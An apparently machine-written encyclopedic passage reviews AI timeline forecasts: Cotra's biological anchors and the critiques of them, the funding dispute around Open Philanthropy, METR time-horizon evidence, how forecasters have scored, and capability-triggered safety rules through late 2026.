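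The evolution anchor gives a much later date, while the lifetime anchor gives a much earlier one. In *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reported the combined result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) rounded the median to 2050 and put the chance by 2036 at about 15%.

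Cotra's long calculation gave a probability of 15%, close to the one Karnofsky had given four years earlier for the same end date. Open Philanthropy had justified its spending with Karnofsky's forecast. Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast the most informative one he knew for transformative AI, though he considered its many assumptions a weakness.

### The billion-dollar training run

Cotra's forecast of spending could be checked long before her forecast of transformative AI. She expected a single training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. AI companies seldom publish their costs, but Epoch AI has estimated that xAI spent about $490 million on training Grok 4, released in July 2025. Cotra's figure was about twice the best public estimate for one of that year's largest runs. That is a good result, given that the largest runs cost a few million dollars when she made the forecast.

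Superforecasters did much worse, despite having two more years of evidence. In 2022 they expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million, according to a comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and Altman has said that it cost more than $100 million, so spending passed the superforecasters' 2030 figure in the same year they gave it.

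### How the median moved

In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 to about 35%. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research might be enough to lead to transformative AI, and that training with short horizons might suffice. In a published discussion in November 2023, she gave a median of about 2036 (13 years away) for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people then did entirely remotely. That target is easier than transformative AI, so the two dates are not strictly comparable.

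Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and guessed that Cotra's dates were earlier still. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) judged her short-term predictions for 2025, made at the end of 2024, very accurate, although she had expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. Matthews works for Cotra's former employer, so he is not a neutral judge.

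Alexander traced most of the original error to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training roughly 30% more efficient each year. Later estimates put the improvement at about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on everything a transformative system must do. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

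Later work found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet made the easy gains. By Alexander's account, Cotra expected the combined effect of money, hardware and algorithms to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts for spending and hardware prices were nearly right, so the gap came mostly from algorithms. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher.

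In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy corrected the calculation by adding the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030.

These corrections do not show that transformative AI will arrive in 2030. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that could raise the world economy's growth rate about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's post still expected that around 2045. The growth of computing has so far tested only the half of her calculation that concerns how much computation people can afford, not the half that concerns how much transformative AI needs.

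### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky criticized that second half in 2021. He argued that a brain and a neural network use computation so differently that the amount one uses can't be used to estimate how much the other needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have predicted that intelligent machines would arrive when computers first used 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the old requirement irrelevant. If deep learning was not going to succeed until the 2050s, he argued, something else would probably succeed first, so Cotra's date was too late.

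In one reply, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits. This is a reasonable defence of the evolution anchor, which can serve as an upper limit even if machines don't resemble brains, provided that engineers, who can plan ahead, waste no more computation than evolution did. The argument does not justify using 2050 as a central date.

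Another reply was that comparisons with nature had worked fairly well elsewhere. If human inventions usually come within a few factors of ten of their natural counterparts, the amount of computation a brain uses is some evidence of how much a machine would need. A researcher who defended this view in 2025 admitted that the published support for it was an eight-page document and that the argument was "kind of crazy", but he thought it better than the alternatives, which were mostly intuition.

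Daniel Kokotajlo gave the most practical answer. He had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, replaced the inputs he disagreed with and obtained a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050, people were choosing inputs to fit a date they already had in mind. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his mind, though he agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions. The exchange suggests that the model was mainly useful for showing people which assumptions they disagreed about. Unlike a difference between two hunches, a disagreement over the speed of algorithmic progress can be settled with data.

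In his retrospective, Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, but that the new paradigm Yudkowsky had allowed for has not appeared. Progress has come largely from more computation and better use of it, as Cotra expected. Alexander also found that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes her result, because the most extreme anchors roughly cancel out. This weakens the objection that her forecast depended on absurd anchors.

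### The dispute over the money

In December 2025 Yudkowsky charged that two bad beliefs had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding: that AGI was about 30 years away and that it had less than a 10% chance of ruining humanity. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI, which he had co-founded, should expect funding decisions on roughly that basis. He asked for evidence from before ChatGPT's release that anyone who expected AGI sooner had controlled substantial sums.

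Yudkowsky did not accept the published 10% chance by 2036 as a defence. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of sinking within a week while someone else is trying to get people into the lifeboats. In his view, a respectable forecaster who treats an emergency as a minor possibility makes others less likely to act.

Karnofsky replied that before 2022 he had given transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and at least a 10% chance by 2036. By late 2025 he thought it had a more than 50% chance of arriving by about 2031, so he accepted that his earlier forecasts might count as bad. But he denied that bad forecasts necessarily led to bad decisions. He wrote that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed ample reason for urgency, and that between 2016 and 2022 he had repeatedly asked what Open Philanthropy should do if transformative AI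 were only ten, five or three years away.

In another reply, a commenter who appears to be Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research went further and estimated that most of the funder's AI safety money had been aimed at cases where AI came within 30 years or posed a risk above 10%. Staff gave those cases more attention than their probability alone would suggest because they thought they could do more good in them. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late, and a grant made today is ten times as useful if it arrives early, then the early case supplies about 71% of the grant's expected value (2 units out of 2.8). On these numbers, a funder who expects AI to arrive late should still choose grants mainly for the early case.

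This answers the claim that a 30-year median must have produced grants suited to a 30-year wait, but not Yudkowsky's complaint about the kind of work that resulted. He thought that researchers who depend on a cautious funder learn to write papers that suit it. By contrast, a researcher whom Open Philanthropy had supported remembered a staff member refusing to share an opinion for fear that grantees would adopt it. Both accounts are recollections by people with a stake in the argument, and one refusal is weak evidence of how hundreds of applicants behaved.

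Cotra posted her report in September 2020, after the OpenAI grant and the first CSET grant, so it cannot have misdirected either. The OpenAI grant is also a counterexample to the strongest form of the charge, because the stated reasons for it include AI arriving within 20 years. This does not show that the grant was a good choice, since Yudkowsky could reply that people who took early dates seriously should not have supported a company trying to build the technology.

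Grant pages cannot settle other parts of the dispute, because they rarely cover how a different date would have changed a decision and do not list rejected proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records $3.75 million for MIRI, an eighth of OpenAI's grant that year. The gap could reflect the funder's timeline, its doubts about MIRI's research, or its wish for a seat on OpenAI's board. Published forecasts may also differ from private ones. One commenter described a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took early dates seriously but would not say so publicly, because they feared attracting more people to build AI.

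An earlier median would not necessarily have meant more money for AI governance. Karnofsky recalled that many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more on technical research and put less effort into policy. If he had accepted their timelines and followed their advice, CSET might have received less money.

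## The forecasts compared with AI in late 2026

Simon's forecast dates passed in 1967 and 1980, and the last of Good's passed in 2004, but five of the best-known forecasts had not reached their dates by December 2026. Those dates range from about 2028 to 2061, partly because the forecasts set different requirements.

| Forecast | Date | What has to exist by then |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | About 2028 | Roughly human-level AGI |
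| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | 2029 | A machine that passes a Turing test by conversing like a person |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–2013 | 2040 | Machines that at least match a typical person in most professions |
| Cotra, 2020 | About 2050 | AI that could raise the world economy's growth rate about tenfold |
| Grace's first survey, 2016 | 2061 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |

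Kurzweil named a single year. The other dates are medians, so the machines could arrive several years late without proving those forecasters wrong.

Kurzweil's forecast is the closest to coming true, because it requires only conversation. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a person, and 73% of the time they took the model for the human. But this doesn't settle Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which uses a much harder test because judges question each candidate for two hours.

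### Evidence that the later dates were too late

The most widely used measure of general progress is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages their successful times. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

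METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the best model's horizon would have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in autumn 2028. With a seven-month doubling time, it would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2030.

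The measure has known faults. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons overstated progress, but the models of late 2026 are far beyond the 2-to-30-minute range.

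As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change the doubling time. An error of that size would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours, but at the current pace it would shift the date for reaching any longer horizon by only about four months.

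Mathematics provides more striking evidence. In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem decades before researchers had expected a solution, and two months later a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used that hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight, which nobody can schedule. People who expected human-level machines late in the century could reasonably argue that no known method would produce such insight, but that argument is now much weaker.

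AI is also doing more of the research at the companies that build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. A November follow-up with the same title reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models. These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does.

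In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's research as a whole was progressing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these figures properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

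Human-level machines could still arrive as late as the median forecasts of 2040, 2050 or 2061, but only if progress slowed sharply or some necessary ability proved much harder than the rest. The evidence is least relevant to the 2061 date, because that forecast covers every task, including physical work, which METR does not measure.

### Evidence that human-level machines have not arrived

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that people had done for pay and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At first the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Despite this large increase, Claude Fable 5.2 still failed on almost six projects in ten. That record does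 not meet even the loosest definition of HLMI used in the forecasts, Müller and Bostrom's, which requires a machine to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

AI models remain weakest at tasks whose results are hard to check. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program, and hard when the task is to choose a good research question. The successes in mathematics therefore come from the kind of work that best suits current training methods.

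METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and vague goals. METR's times are also closer to what a new hire would need than to what a professional who already knows the project would need.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure how much difference this makes by comparing extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own agents. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon in September was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times his estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

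The gap is real, but the 80% standard probably exaggerates it. Critics told Naam that some tasks people give to agents may be impossible. If 15% are, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests a horizon about a tenth of METR's. At METR's doubling time, a tenfold gap means a delay of about a year. If agents improve at real work as slowly as Naam thinks, the delay will be much longer.

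The economy does not resemble one that transformative AI has changed. Cotra's definition implies growth of 20% to 30% a year, enough to double the world economy roughly every three years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double. American unemployment was 4.0% in November. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because companies were investing heavily in AI, but that investment pays people to build data centres and doesn't show that AI is replacing workers.

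There are some signs of harm to young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but did not find the same across the workforce.

These figures are good evidence that AI has not had a transformative effect, but weaker evidence about what machines can do, because businesses are slow to adopt new technology. They also provide little evidence about whether AGI will come soon, because even Todd, who takes AGI by 2030 seriously, predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for some time.

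### How recent forecasters have scored

Forecasters now make predictions about AI that come due within a year or two. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. AI Digest, an explanatory website, had recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Todd compared his forecasts with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the panel's newer answers.

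| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems, end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks, end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs, end of 2025 | AI Digest group | 88% | 80.9% |
| The same software test, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest group | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
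| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| METR horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The AI Digest group predicted most of the test scores well but badly underestimated revenue. It also overestimated public alarm. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

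The group did no better than chance at predicting whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. Its median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, giving an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the largest error was underestimating how far models could help people without expertise make such weapons, the kind of risk governments most need to anticipate.

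Half of the group expected HLMI by 2030. They scored about the same as those who expected it later, so a good record over one year is poor evidence that a forecaster's date for HLMI is right. One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI cites the economist Ege Erdil, who expects HLMI to take several decades because he thinks the tests are weaker evidence of general ability than other people believe.

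Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the actual pace of change with the pace they had predicted. They had a stake in the result, but they published the spreadsheet. In February 2026 they estimated the actual pace at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. The figure depends on how they average, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February.

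In November, Lifland and colleagues found an error in the other direction. They calculated from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the company five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of such a large effect by then. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

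Todd's worst forecast concerned mathematics. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a great open problem by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The critic Gary Marcus called his 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". By contrast, Todd thought in October that his revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, might prove too high.

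A forecaster can also overcorrect. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in March 2026, a METR researcher noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. The researcher no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. In November, METR's highest estimate of the task length at which AI succeeds half the time was 27 hours, only slightly above 24, though METR had made the tasks harder in the meantime.

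### How far present forecasts disagree

Forecasts made in late 2026 still differ by more than 20 years. In April and May 2026, the experts on the LEAP panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, while Lifland and colleagues expect fully automated AI research in 2027. Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis give dates close to the early end of this range.

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
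| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis, as reported in October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
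| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | 2050 |

Definitions account for part of the gap. Legg's minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, full AGI would also match exceptional achievements, such as inventing scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years later. The article covers an earlier interview in which he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, which would put full AGI in the early 2030s. Digg reported his higher figures in November 2026.

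Hassabis uses a demanding definition of AGI but still gives an early date. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes Hassabis's proposed "Einstein test", which would check whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

The LEAP question has several conditions that make its date later. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Most of the panel must also agree that the system exists, which could take experts years.

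The headline date of 2050 overstates the panel's confidence. The experts gave only an 80% chance that human-level machine intelligence would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. If the group's medians are treated as one person's opinions, the chance is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and it reaches 50% around 2057.

But definitions cannot explain the whole gap, because Lifland and colleagues set a higher standard of ability than LEAP and still expect machines to meet it sooner. They give at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The LEAP experts gave about a 20% chance that AI would beat the 90th percentile by 2039. Lifland and colleagues do assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and they had seen METR's report on Anthropic, which came out six months after the LEAP survey. But in August, Kokotajlo had already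 given a 50% chance that AI research would be automated before 2029.

Sarma and colleagues reach the same conclusion about AGI forecasts in general, noting that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree greatly. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts of roughly the same event, the automation of most purely cognitive work, and the dates still differ by many years. However, the forecasts tended to move in the same direction. Between 2023 and early 2025 most forecasters moved their dates earlier, during 2025 several moved them later, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

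The LEAP experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. On average they gave a 35% chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, well above the 20% chance implied for AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may arise because the two figures combine answers differently. Some experts may also expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. If so, a planner who looks only at the AGI date will prepare too late.

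One disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who revised Cotra's model in 2023, separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's findings. He thinks the findings strongly support an earlier date for automating AI research, but only moderately support an intelligence explosion afterwards. The explosion requires a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which leads to more progress and therefore even better AI. METR's findings suggest that the extra labour has helped so far, but a shortage of computers for running experiments could still slow the loop.

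The methods behind the forecast for 2027 are less independent than they appear. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the recent rate of progress, the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated, and its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them. The resulting dates range from early 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these inputs come from Anthropic or from METR's study of it. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will be wrong together.

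### Hinton and Bengio's revisions in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their forecasts well before most of this evidence existed. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, so colleagues could not dismiss them as outsiders. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. He then gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043), "without much confidence".

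Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he, Hinton and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. He worried most that it might take only about five years, because preparing for it would take longer. Scientists have rarely given a government both a revised forecast and an estimate of the time needed to prepare, and based their argument on comparing the two.

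In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose the pause if companies refused. Geoffrey Hinton did not sign it. In May both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

That October they and more than 20 other researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which gave the forecast as a reason for action. They wrote that AI might outperform people in many critical areas within that decade or the next. They asked governments to make developers register their most powerful models and give auditors access to them, and to hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen. They also wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.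 They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

Governments clearly listened to Bengio, who led a scientific report on AI safety for about 30 countries after the international AI summit in Britain in November 2023. It is much less clear that his revised date mattered to them, because ChatGPT had already brought AI to officials' attention, and a famous scientist's alarm might have been enough even if he had given no date.

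In a revised version of the paper, published in *Science* in 2024, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors added a proposal that depends less on dates. Strict requirements would take effect automatically if AI reached certain abilities, and would relax if progress slowed.

### Rules that depend on ability instead of dates

Sarma and colleagues give similar advice in their 2026 report for RAND. They want governments to prepare plans for early AGI and decide in advance which observations would make them reassess. Their two examples are AI that completes software projects of several weeks without help and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. They would match the evidence to the policy, basing safety rules on dangerous abilities and help for workers on actual job losses.

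A law that took effect in 2040 because of Müller and Bostrom's median would come too late if human-level machines arrived in 2030, and would burden people needlessly if they arrived in 2080. A rule that takes effect when machines reach a stated ability works in both cases, and people can support it without agreeing on a date.

Setting a capability trigger still requires a forecast, because the trigger has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before AI can do a year's work, or 2,000 hours, on its own, and needs two years to prepare them. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the government can wait until the horizon reaches about 186 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the government has to start at about 20 hours, which the best public models have already passed. The right trigger depends on the pace of progress, which forecasters have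 often misjudged.

RAND's examples also show how hard it can be to tell whether AI has crossed a line. By March 2026, according to the METR researcher, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. A person might need weeks or months for either. But these jobs were very well specified and the agents did them imperfectly, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether AI had passed RAND's test for software.

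Anthropic has tried such a rule on itself. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed. A draft of its share prospectus said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amended version on 10 November 2026 said it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The technical report on its newest model, dated one day earlier, said this model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

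The two statements are consistent because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But they show that a forecast triggered a rule meant to depend on measured ability. This is sensible if waiting for proof would leave too little time to respond. However, relying on a forecast also brings back the disagreement about timing that such rules are supposed to avoid, and in this case the forecast comes from the company that has to follow the rule.

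Others had reached a conclusion sooner. Cotra, who now works at METR, read its report and Anthropic's policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On METR's central estimate, progress had roughly doubled, but Lifland and colleagues attributed only a 1.7-fold increase to AI, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold may depend on which figure counts under its policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI companies track the automation of their research in a standard, shareable form, and that outside organisations test what the models can do. Without these measures, governments that tie rules to this threshold will have to rely on the companies to say when they have crossed it.
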